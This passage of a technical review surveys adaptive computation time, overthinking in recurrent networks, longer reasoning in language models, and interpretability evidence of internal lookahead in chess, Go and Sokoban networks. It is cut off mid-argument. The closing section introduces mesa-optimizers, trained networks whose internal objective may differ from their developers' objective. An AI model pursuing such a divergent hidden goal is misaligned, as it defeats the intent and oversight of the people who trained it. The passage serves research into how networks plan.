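For example, scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 add up to 1.1, so the network stops after three steps with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If its estimates at those steps are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the answer is their weighted average, 0.36. As in MCTS, an early mistake still affects the average after later steps have corrected it.

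Training adds a penalty for computation, called the ponder cost, which is *N* + *R* multiplied by a constant that the researcher chooses. In the example, the penalty is 3.6 times that constant. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) explains that *N* changes only in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Gradient descent instead reduces *R* by raising the earlier halting scores, which makes the network more likely to stop sooner. The constant corresponds to the cost of computing in Russell and Wefald's rule, but the network never calculates how much it would gain from another step.

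PonderNet, which Banino, Balaguer and Blundell introduced in 2021, treats halting as a matter of probability. If *λ<sub>n</sub>* is the chance of stopping at step *n* after reaching it, the overall chance of stopping there is

$$p_n = \lambda_n\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_i)$$

*Reasoning with Memory Augmented Neural Networks for Language Comprehension* (2016) had used the same formula in a network that answers questions about a text. With *λ* at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 for the first three steps, the network stops at those steps 10, 27 and 44 per cent of the time, and continues past them the other 19 per cent. PonderNet weights the error at each step by *p<sub>n</sub>* instead of averaging the outputs, so each step has to produce a usable answer on its own. A second term in the training loss keeps the stopping probabilities close to a preset distribution, which limits the number of steps.

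Other designs apply adaptive computation to language models and image networks. The Universal Transformer of 2018 repeats one block of layers and uses Graves's method to decide how many times to do so for each token (a word or part of a word). According to *Adaptive Computation with Elastic Input Sequence* (2023), it solved some tasks that an ordinary transformer failed completely. The paper's own method varies the number of extra input tokens instead of the number of layers. It has no trained halting unit and stops based on how evenly the network spreads its probability over the tokens it could add next.

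More steps do not always help these networks. *Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* includes an example, about a bird standing on a line, that its network got wrong after several steps but would have got right after one. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but later experiments with recurrent networks found the same problem on a much larger scale.

### Running longer on harder problems

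In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on easy problems and gave them extra steps on harder ones. One task was to report, for each bit in a string, whether the number of ones up to that point was odd. Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved about 25 to 35 per cent of 40-bit strings with 9 to 11 steps, and more than 90 per cent with more steps. Another task was to mark the shortest path through a maze. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved about half of 13 × 13 mazes with the 20 steps used in training, and more than 70 per cent with five more.

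The researchers also trained the networks on 600,000 easy chess puzzles and tested them on 100,000 harder ones. Extra steps helped here too, but only modestly. The researchers warn that a puzzle's difficulty for people may be a poor measure of how much computation it needs.

The number of steps limits these networks much as depth limits a tree search. Each step carries information only a few squares across the image, so the network can't connect the two ends of a large maze in a few steps. Factors other than reach also matter, since ordinary networks with the same reach but separate weights for every layer did much worse on the longer bit strings.

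Schwarzschild and colleagues used a simple halting rule. After each full run, they took the answer from the step at which the network was most confident. They needed such a rule because a network's output could become wrong after being correct. In one maze, the output was correct for two steps, and then a few squares on the path changed.

*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this *overthinking*. When the earlier design ran for many more steps than it had trained with, its accuracy on slightly harder mazes and bit strings collapsed. Chess networks got much worse after about 70 steps, having trained with at most 30. Taking the answer from the step where the network was most confident helped only slightly.

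Their first remedy, *recall*, gives the network a fresh copy of the problem at every step. Without it, the network has to keep the problem in its internal state, where small errors can build up until it has lost part of the maze. In the second remedy, the researchers run the network for a random number of steps during training, then train it to reach the solution from the result in a further random number of steps. This discourages it from learning an action that works only at, say, the fifth step, and teaches it to continue from imperfect partial solutions.

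With both remedies, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved more than 97 per cent of 512-bit strings after about 200 steps, while the earlier design solved none. On 59 × 59 mazes, recall alone gave an average accuracy of 83 per cent, and adding the new training raised it to 97 per cent. The networks also solved 74 per cent of 201 × 201 mazes, with 2,000 steps for a maze of that size. In chess, accuracy rose by about 4 per cent, but it no longer fell as the number of steps increased.

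Bansal and colleagues found that the improved networks settle into a stable state. The change from one step to the next shrinks, whereas without recall it grows rapidly. When the researchers replaced a network's internal state with one from a different maze, the network with recall still returned to the solution of the original maze. Such a network doesn't need a precise halting rule, because running it for too long does no harm.

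A stable answer can still be wrong. The chess networks kept their accuracy after many steps, but further steps did not fix their failures on some puzzles.

Penalising long computation can also prevent a network from learning a method that extends to harder problems. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues used a training loss that favoured short running times. Accuracy on 512-bit strings fell to 72 per cent, and the network solved 93.8 per cent of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 mazes. Their penalty differed from Graves's ponder cost, so the result doesn't show that his method has the same weakness. *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023) reports that networks with a version of his halting rule adjusted to difficulty levels missing from their training.

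### Longer reasoning in language models

Language models that write out their reasoning can also get worse with more of it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Gema and co-workers, found that accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high as the reasoning grew longer. The researchers therefore built five main tasks to expose the problem and added 15 tasks related to safety. They counted a decline only if accuracy changed by more than 2 per cent and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Longer reasoning did lower accuracy on some of the tasks. Because the researchers designed the tasks to find failures, the results don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

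They also tried tasks from an earlier competition where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning hurt performance little on these tasks, which suggests that the declines from longer reasoning and from larger model size have different causes.

Training can change how a model responds to extra reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. Without special training, accuracy fell sharply as the reasoning grew longer. With standard reinforcement learning, results were erratic and longer reasoning had no clear benefit. When training rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose to a peak of 76.5 per cent. Adding a penalty for excessive reasoning gave a slightly higher peak of 77.1 per cent, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

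These declines resemble overthinking in recurrent networks, since in both cases each step builds on earlier ones and an error can persist. But the cause is probably different, because a language model normally has access to the question at every step and so already has something like recall. Training a model to recover from its own mistakes, as Bansal and colleagues did with random starting points, seems a more promising parallel.

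### When a learned rule misses a volatile position

Like a quiescence test, a halting rule uses more computation where an estimate is likely to change. Quiescence search checks the board for captures, and this check doesn't depend on the evaluator's accuracy. It misses quiet threats and zugzwang, but programmers know about these gaps and can add special rules. A learned rule usually detects instability from the program's searches or the network's confidence. If the network gives a wrong evaluation with high confidence and further search doesn't change it, the rule will treat the position as quiet.

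This could happen with Lan and colleagues' method, which trains networks on labels that compare a search with a longer search by the same program. KataGo often gives itself a high chance of winning until just before it loses a ring of stones. If a program like this ranks the same losing move first from the first simulation to the last, the label will mark the search as settled from the start. The network would then learn to stop sooner in the positions where the program is most wrong. Lan and colleagues did not test for this, and playing against a version of the same program would be unlikely to reveal it, because the opponent has the same blind spots.

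Stopping in a blind spot is harmful when the program is wrong but a longer search would correct it. If no search within the program's limits would find the right move, further computation has zero or negative value, and the program loses nothing by stopping. The harmful cases for KataGo include most of the ring positions that Wang and colleagues selected from its losses with 1,600 visits. If KataGo's preferred move had stayed the same throughout those visits, a stopping network trained with a 1,600-visit limit would have learned to treat these positions as settled.

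To measure the problem, researchers could collect positions like these, where an endgame database or an expert's analysis gives the correct move and a longer search finds it. They could then compare how often the stopping rule ends the search too early in known blind spots and in ordinary positions that need just as much search. A much higher rate in the blind spots would be strong evidence that the rule shares the evaluator's errors. They would need to keep the two rates separate, because an average over ordinary games would hide the difference. If one position in 1,000 belongs to a blind spot, and the rule stops too early in 90 per cent of these positions and 4 per cent of the others, the overall rate is 4.09 per cent, almost the same as with no blind spot.

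Researchers could run a similar test on a recurrent network by letting it continue past the point where its halting rule would have stopped it, and counting the wrong answers that later steps correct. In chess, they could also compare a learned rule directly with quiescence search. If the rule stops at a position where a capture search changes the score by several pawns, it has classified a volatile position as quiet.

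## How far trained networks look ahead internally

A network that picks a strong move without a search program may have calculated what follows the move, or it may have learned that such moves tend to succeed in similar positions. The move alone isn't enough to tell which. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of future moves in game-playing networks' *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and altered them to see whether the choice of move changes.

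### Swapping activations between two boards

The most detailed evidence comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. The researchers ran the network without tree search, so it processed each position once and returned a probability for every legal move. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, which lets researchers look for signs of a future move in the activations of the squares that move involves.

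In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though no piece moves there until the third ply.

*Activation patching* tests this. The researchers run the network on the puzzle and on a "corrupted" board, where changing one pawn or the position of one piece makes the winning move bad. They then rerun the original puzzle, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the corrupted board. If the probability of the winning move falls sharply, the replaced activations contained information that the network needed.

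Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning line. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller Leela network gave any of the winner's moves a probability above 10 per cent, or if the full network gave any of them less than 50 per cent. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent. The results therefore apply to positions where lookahead is unusually likely, and don't measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

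The researchers measured effects in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the winning move's probability to the combined probability of all other moves. Patching the third ply's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the corrupted square and the landing squares of the first and third plies, the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent. In later layers, the first ply's landing square became the most important.

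One *attention head*, a component that passes information between squares, seems to help with this shift. It assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. Zeroing only the weight that carries information from the third ply's landing square to the first ply's lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, however, the single weight mattered less, so the network must also use other routes.

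Another 78 of the network's 360 attention heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third ply was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing information out of the square where the rook would land. They did the same for knights and bishops. In puzzles with lines longer than three plies, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking heads for a different piece had little effect. The network therefore seems to use information about what the piece could do after it arrives.

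The researchers also trained a probe, a small model that predicts something from a network's activations. Given the first ply's landing square, the probe identified the third ply's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent when they trained it on a network with random weights. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the patching experiments are needed to test whether the network uses this information.

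### A future move or a familiar combination?

These interventions show that, in the selected puzzles, the network's choice of move depends on information it stores on a square that becomes important two plies later. They suggest that the network represents the third ply as a future move and uses that representation to choose the first.

A learned pattern could produce similar results without lookahead. Suppose the network has learned to sacrifice a knight on g6 whenever a rook can reach h4 and certain pieces surround the king. Recognising this pattern requires information about h4, so patching that square would disrupt the network's choice. A probe could identify h4 as the rook's destination because the rook usually goes there in this pattern. Comparison with the network with random weights doesn't rule out this explanation, because that network has learned no patterns.

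The corrupted boards may also make the third ply stand out. Jenner and colleagues selected changes that affected the full network's choice but barely affected the small network's. In the example, the changed square is h6, on the same file as the mating rook. If the change spoils the checkmate, the difference between the two runs would naturally appear on h4. The result still shows that the full network detects a problem that the small one misses, but not that it does so by playing through the line.

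The effects were generally weaker when the first two plies landed on different squares. They landed on the same square in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before selection. In these cases the opponent was usually capturing a sacrificed piece, so much of the evidence comes from sacrifices.

### Seven plies and two lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to lines of five and seven plies. Probes could still find information about the seventh ply's landing square, but with low accuracy. Patching the fifth ply's square affected most of the types of five-ply puzzle that Cruz tested, though to very different degrees.

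The difference depended on which moves shared a square. A future move had the strongest effect when the opponent's previous move captured the piece that had just moved. The effect was weaker when all three moves landed on different squares, and weakest when the future move landed on the square of the opponent's previous move. This pattern held whether the three moves came at the start of the line or later. The attention head that links the third ply to the first also seems to carry information back from the fifth, and a second head plays a similar role mainly in lines that don't end in checkmate.

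A mechanism that works at several points in a line is more general than a memorised first move of a combination. But learned tactical patterns would probably also depend on who captures where, as this mechanism does. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on positions outside its training data or with slightly changed rules.

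Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave two moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third ply's landing square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, so information about a later move in one line can shift the choice between lines. This doesn't show that the network assigns a value to the end of each line and backs it up by minimax. The opponent's moves had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle where they landed on squares not shared with other moves, although probes could find information about them.

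### Correct moves that disappear

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined how Leela's preferred move changes from layer to layer. They used a *logit lens*, which removes the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and converts what remains into move probabilities using the network's normal output stage. They then played the resulting versions against one another, with each version always playing its most probable move.

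| Last layer included (numbered from 0) | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 11 | 1,117 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

The early ratings may understate what those layers have computed, because the output stage was trained to use only the final layer. But the ratings are far from random. In one puzzle that requires a knight sacrifice, captures rate highest in the early layers. The sacrifice leads at layer 6 with 27 per cent, falls behind a losing queen check at layer 9, leads again at layer 11 and falls behind a rook move at layer 12. It gets 88 per cent in the final output.

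In other puzzles, the network ranks the correct move first at some point but no longer does by the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. The full network solved 88.6 per cent of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, and other figures in the paper imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles. The network still solves 63 per cent of forgotten puzzles just before the final layer's last processing stage. Luck is a less convincing explanation for these than for correct moves found by an early layer, which might, for example, favour captures.

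The researchers collected 8,648 such puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests to check whether lookahead had failed in them. The third ply's landing square again had an unusually large effect. Probes identified the third ply with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In one forgotten checkmate, setting the single attention weight to zero cut the winning move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

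About 87 per cent of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent Leela's network chose a quiet move instead. Yet in 97 per cent, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so a one-ply search comparing those two positions would have selected the correct move.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a learned bias towards safe play. They compared the moves each layer favoured with terms from an old hand-written Stockfish evaluator, such as king safety and threats, and found that late layers put more weight on safety. They then shifted the activations after layer 13 to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles and raised the share of the 10,000 puzzles solved to about 92 per cent. Random shifts had much less effect.

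Shifting the activations along this direction changes the network's choice of move. It is weaker evidence that the network had computed the correct move and then discarded it. In the forgotten puzzles, 77 per cent of the correct moves are checks, so any change that favours aggressive moves should raise the score. With the shift, the network also solved 34 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier answer to recover, and failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

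The final layer is very useful on average. It raises the network's rating by 598 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97 per cent against the version without it. Search usually corrects the layer's mistakes in forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, the correct move received 93 per cent of the visits on average, so training would have rewarded that move if these positions had come up. Other Leela networks also have forgotten puzzles, but the researchers tested the causes in only one network.

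### A missed checkmate in a newer network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network, BT4, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke its activations into simpler components, many of which respond to a recognisable feature such as a pawn or a rook's line of defence. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture.

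The researchers tested several components involved in the choice. When they made the network treat h7 as defended by Black's rook, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 per cent. When they turned off the component that detects White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, the probability rose to 90.6 per cent. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overvalued defence. But turning off the component also sharply lowered the scores of the two rival moves, by 3.1 and 4.2 on the network's logarithmic scale, while the checkmate's score rose by 1.5. The experiment shows that information about the pawn affects the choice, but not that the network had recognised the checkmate and suppressed it.

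The paper also supports Cruz's finding that the network processes different moves separately. For each position, the researchers compared the 100 components that most influenced each of the two leading moves. The average overlap was equivalent to about 13 shared components. Some separation is likely anyway, because the network scores a move from the final activations on its starting and landing squares. Lin and colleagues report that their method also recovered the lookahead Jenner and colleagues described, but they illustrate this with a single position.

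Using deeper layers is not in itself a sign of lookahead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) turns off each attention head in turn in a network with an adjustable Elo setting. At higher settings, the heads that mattered most for knight forks were in deeper layers. But Jenner and colleagues give the fork as an example of a tactic that a network might recognise from the current arrangement of pieces, without considering future moves.

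### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player can push boxes but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no search program. They found activations that predict its actions about 50 steps ahead and causally affect its behavior. Those 50 steps are hard to compare with seven plies in chess, because many Sokoban steps are walking to the next box and there is no opponent to choose a different reply.

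The plan becomes longer and better over the network's first few steps, so a push based on the earliest version is more likely to be a mistake. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra computation before it has to commit. The researchers show that training encourages this, so the network has in effect learned when to delay acting without a separate halting rule. To see why training might encourage circling, suppose that solving a level is worth 10 points and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. Walking in a circle for four steps loses 0.4 points, so this is worthwhile if the extra computation raises the chance of success by more than 4 percentage points.

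*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how the network builds its plans. The network stores them in channels called path channels. Each channel is a map of the level for one direction of movement, and a high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction.

Suppose a box is on the second square of a corridor and its goal is on the sixth. The finished plan has high values in the "right" channel on squares two to five. The network's weights extend a plan forwards from the box, from square two to three, and backwards from the goal, from square five to four. If each round of computation added one square at each end, a long route would take about half as many rounds as extending it from one end. Obstacles produce negative values in the channels, which discourage routes through the obstacles.

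This is stronger evidence of planning than the Leela experiments provide, because the researchers found part of the calculation in the weights. The weights encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game. By repeatedly extending a route, the network can build one it has never encountered, even if each extension is a learned local pattern. The 2024 study also found that the trained network could be extended to much larger levels than those in its training. Memorized positions and their likely continuations would not easily explain that.

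This description explains how a route can grow, but not how the network chooses the order of the boxes or whether it rejects a route that would trap one of them. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bush and co-workers as further evidence that networks can learn to plan in Sokoban.

### Learning an engine's answers

A network can also learn from the results of search without copying the search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network on Stockfish's evaluations. "Amortized" means most of the computation happens during training, so the finished network can answer quickly.

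The network reached grandmaster strength without tree search, according to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). In a comparison on tactical puzzles cited by Jenner and colleagues, it was about as strong as the Leela network they studied, though the best Leela networks did better. Ratings for such networks vary widely with the opponents and conditions. On Lichess, a program using a slightly smaller Leela network was rated over 2,600. Sandmann and colleagues' version of the network Jenner's group studied was rated between about 2,100 and 2,300, playing only against other programs.

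A program described as playing "without search" can still look ahead a little. Jenner and colleagues note that a program plays better when it uses a network to evaluate the position after each legal move than when it plays the policy network's top-ranked move. The first method is a one-ply search with a learned evaluator.

Playing strength shows that a network can reproduce much of what search finds, but not how. Jenner and colleagues think Ruoss and colleagues' network might look ahead internally because its design and strength resemble Leela's. On this evidence, it is at least as plausible that the network relies on patterns that don't involve future moves, since training on engine evaluations rewards any pattern that predicts them.

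*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* includes an example where looking ahead would help little. Its network finds the only drawing move in a fortress and correctly evaluates the position as a draw. As shown earlier, an ordinary search may need 100 plies to establish the draw, so the network probably recognises the fortress by its structure. To find out whether a network trained on engine evaluations also looks ahead, researchers would need to patch its activations as they did with Leela's, preferably in positions where the familiar continuation fails.

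## Which search failures internal lookahead could inherit

The experiments on Leela and the Sokoban network show that some networks use information about future moves, but not that they make the same mistakes as search programs. Most claims that they do are still conjecture. Each search failure occurs under its own conditions, and a network can meet the conditions for one but not another.

### A cutoff inside the network

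A horizon effect requires a cutoff, an estimate that misses what lies beyond it, and a move that pushes a consequence past it. A network that processes each position once has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. This gives it a cutoff, though not at a definite ply, because each layer works on every square at once and might advance a line by several plies or by none.

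Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured a cutoff of this kind in language models. They used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model receives the links and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first node on that branch without writing out any reasoning. The branches all look alike, so the model has to trace the links from one end to the other. They trained each model on one branch length at a time, using only the final answer as the training signal.

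| Model | Longest branch at which it beat chance |
|---|---|
| Small transformer with 8 layers | 3 nodes |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3 nodes |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | 5 nodes |
| GPT-5.4, given examples but no training | 7 nodes |

Adding layers to the small transformer did not help, so its number of layers was not the limit. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Saparov and colleagues in which small networks trained on a mixture of short and long problems handled at least 15 steps almost perfectly. The cutoffs in the table therefore reflect what the networks learned in training more than what they could in principle compute. Models trained on five-step problems also beat chance on problems of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did.

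The wrong answers also suggest a cutoff. For Qwen 2.5-7B, 95 per cent of them were nodes on the correct branch but too far from the centre. The model probably traced the branch back from its end and answered with the node it had reached. This can push accuracy below chance, because a model that always names the second node on the correct branch is never right, while with two branches, guessing between the two nodes nearest the centre is right half the time.

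No choice in a star graph delays a consequence, so these errors show a horizon without a horizon effect.

### How training can compensate for the cutoff

Training adjusts all of a network's layers together to improve its final choice. If the lookahead stops too early in a familiar kind of position, training can change how later layers use the result. Suppose a network gives up a pawn to delay the loss of the bishop in Berliner's position. If training includes similar positions and its search is deep enough to find the loss, the training target will favour another move. The network can improve without looking further ahead, by learning that attacking a knight does not rescue a trapped bishop.

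*Playing Chess with Limited Look Ahead* (Maesumi, 2020) combined a trained evaluator with a deliberately shallow search. The program's moves were as strong as Stockfish's in about 83 per cent of the sample positions. Maesumi concludes that the evaluator had encoded "some semblance of look ahead knowledge". The result fits that explanation, but a good evaluator could match Stockfish in many positions without knowledge of future moves.

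Ladders in Go provide more direct evidence. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied 50 pairs of boards with Leela Zero's network, which has no separate routine for ladders. Both boards in a pair contained the start of a ladder, but one had an extra stone further along the diagonal that would let the chased stones escape. The network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40 per cent without the extra stone and 3 per cent with it. Du then copied activations from the board with the extra stone into the other board. Copying just one of the network's 256 channels in the first five of its 40 layers produced 80 per cent of the difference.

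Information in this network travels at most two points per layer, so the network evaluates the ladder almost as soon as information about the distant stone can arrive. If the stone is eight points away horizontally and vertically, the chase takes about 32 plies, so the network cannot be simulating it at one ply per layer. It has probably learned to detect stones in the ladder's path.

A learned shortcut can be wrong in positions that were rare in training. Suppose a delaying move fails in 95 per cent of the training positions where it is available and saves the game in the rest. A network that can't tell these cases apart does best by always rejecting the move, so it also rejects the move when the delay would have worked. The horizon effect causes the opposite error in a search program, which plays delaying moves that only push a loss past its search depth.

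A network that looks ahead internally may therefore make most of its horizon errors in unfamiliar positions with unusually long forced lines or delaying moves. Nobody appears to have tested this in a chess network, and many of the known errors have other causes. In the forgotten puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues, for example, 46 per cent of the correct lines end in checkmate. About half of those checkmates take only three plies, well within the range over which Leela's network uses future moves.

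### Volatile positions without extra computation

Leela's network runs the same 15 layers on every position, so unlike quiescence search, it cannot compute for longer when captures are pending. An exchange of eight captures on one square takes eight alternating choices to resolve, but the network has no more layers for it than for an exchange of two.

The network can learn common exchanges from its training games, so it isn't necessarily worse at volatile positions. The conjecture is again about unfamiliar cases, such as a long exchange with an unusual order of captures.

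Two findings bear on this indirectly. Wang and colleagues note that Go programs occasionally miss a capture available on the next move. KataGo reduces this problem with a separate algorithm that counts liberties and passes the counts to the network. These errors occur in volatile positions, but miscounting liberties explains them just as well as a lack of computation does. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) gives a transformer extra internal steps before it answers, which raised its accuracy on 9 × 9 Sudoku from 15 to 35 per cent, but the experiment did not compare volatile problems with quiet ones.

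A direct test would use chess positions where a capture search changes the score by several pawns. Researchers could compare the network's error rate in these positions with its error rate in quiet positions that are equally rare in its training games.

### Is pathology likely?

Lookahead pathology is most likely when a search backs up coarse, noisy estimates and neighbouring positions have unrelated values. Researchers don't know whether most of these conditions hold inside a network.

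Nobody has shown that Leela's network backs up values by minimax or by averaging. Jenner and colleagues studied lookahead along a single line and did not test whether the network compares lines. Cruz found evidence that one line can affect the choice of another, but this does not show which rule the network uses. Activations can take many values, which would make pathology less likely, but the network might still reduce a future position to something as coarse as "checkmate" or "no checkmate". Its internal errors are also unlikely to be independent, because the same weights produce all the estimates, whereas the classical calculations assume independent errors.

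Chess is a poor place to look for lookahead pathology because most neighbouring positions have related values. A network trained on Pearl's board-splitting game would be a better subject, if it learned to look ahead at all. Researchers would then have to vary how far the network looked ahead on the same board.

Lookahead pathology means that looking further ahead makes the answer to the same problem worse. Some known results resemble it but have different causes. Leela's network loses some correct moves in its late layers, but a layer does not correspond to a ply, and the network's rating rises with every layer. In the star graphs, accuracy falls because the problem gets longer.

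### One network proposes and judges

KataGo's search can correct a misevaluated ring of stones by reaching a position in which the opponent has captured it. Internal lookahead has no exact board, and the same weights must propose moves, represent the resulting positions and evaluate them. If the network misevaluates a ring in the current position, it will probably also misevaluate it in the future positions it represents.

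A network that answers in a single pass has no independent check on its answer. We can only guess whether any lookahead it does preserves or worsens a blind spot. KataGo without search lost every game to the ring attack, but this doesn't show that its network was looking ahead.

A network's outputs can disagree even when they share weights. In nearly all the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value estimate favoured the correct move. But Sandmann and colleagues obtained those estimates by making each move on the board and running the network again, as an external search does.

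Changing how a network combines information can also weaken a blind spot. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ten-block Go networks, one fully convolutional and one with three transformer blocks. In games that started with a ring already on the board, the attacker succeeded 70 per cent of the time against the first network and 24 per cent against the second. The attacker had not trained against either network, and one trained against the second may succeed more often. But the difference suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from how the network relates distant points, and a network with no lookahead could have the same weakness.

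### The same mistakes without search

This objection applies to the other predictions too. Long forced lines and strange exchanges are rare in training games, so a network that only recognised patterns would also tend to get them wrong. Its errors could look just like those of a search that stopped too soon.

When a Go network fails at ladders, it is hard to tell whether a lookahead process ran out of steps or the pattern was hard to learn. Ju and colleagues tested how well their networks' activations predicted whether the chased stones would escape. Accuracy was 59 per cent for the convolutional network and 80 per cent for the mixed network. Ten convolutional blocks can carry information about 20 points, enough to cross the board, so distance alone does not explain the difference. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) found ladders the hardest of four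 patterns to detect in the activations of two Go networks. A network trained to imitate players often misplayed them. Both results fit either explanation.

In a comment on Du's post, an expert Go player describes positions where Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group was one move from capture. The commenter concludes that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" that usually work but fail in rare cases. Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, goes further and argues that a network with a limited number of steps has to approximate an open-ended search with a series of heuristics. On this view, lookahead and pattern recognition partly overlap as explanations.

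A process that works through a line step by step should fail when the line gets too long, even if each step is familiar, whereas a collection of patterns should fail on unfamiliar patterns, even in short lines.

### A test with matched positions

Researchers could separate these predictions by making a forced line longer without changing its result. For example, White has a king on g1, a rook on a1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on b3 and pawns on b5, f7, g7 and h7. White checkmates with 1.Ra8. If Black's rook is on b7 instead, it can block the check, and checkmate takes three plies: 1.Ra8+ Rb8 2.Rxb8. The block doesn't change White's first move or the result. Moving the rook from b3 to b4 is a control because it changes the board but leaves the checkmate at one ply.

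Any strong network would solve these positions, so a real test would need harder ones, with versions of perhaps three, five, seven and nine plies. It could work as follows:

1. An exact solver confirms that the same first move wins in every version.
2. The researchers match the long versions with controls that are equally unfamiliar but no longer. They could use a much smaller network to check that the two sets are equally hard to solve by pattern recognition.
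3. They measure how the winning move's probability changes with the length of the line.
4. They patch the activations on the landing square of the decisive last move, first to remove information about that move and then to supply it from a shorter version.

| Measurement | If the network works through the line | If it only recognises patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on longer lines, with familiarity matched | Falls at a similar length for different tactics | Shows no common limit |
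| Removing information about the last move | Matters until accuracy falls, then has little effect | Has an effect that does not depend on that length |
| Supplying that information in a failed long line | Often restores the winning move | Helps no more than supplying other features of the pattern |

To test for the horizon effect, researchers would have the network play the losing side. If it has the effect, it should start to prefer a delaying move that worsens its position when the losing line is just long enough for the delay to push the loss past the network's lookahead cutoff.

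The result might still be unclear. A network could use information about the last move to complete either a learned pattern or a calculation, so the third measurement would mean little without the first. The network may also do both at once.

Du's ladder experiment is a close precedent because it combines matched boards with patching, but the extra stone changes the ladder's result rather than its length. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* describes how to identify moves that do not affect the winner's strategy, which could help researchers confirm that an added move is harmless. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* proposes studying internal search in a simpler setting, small transformers that solve mazes. Researchers could easily lengthen a path in a maze without adding choices.

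### Learned search and its objectives

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, also ask whether networks search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained network that is itself an optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one its developers used in training.

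The paper includes a simple model of when training would favour internal search. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of options. Training has *P* bits to spend and must prepare the network for *N* situations that each need a different policy. It can spend *f*(*x*) bits on giving the network the ability to contribute *x* bits of its own search in each situation. The total for each situation is then

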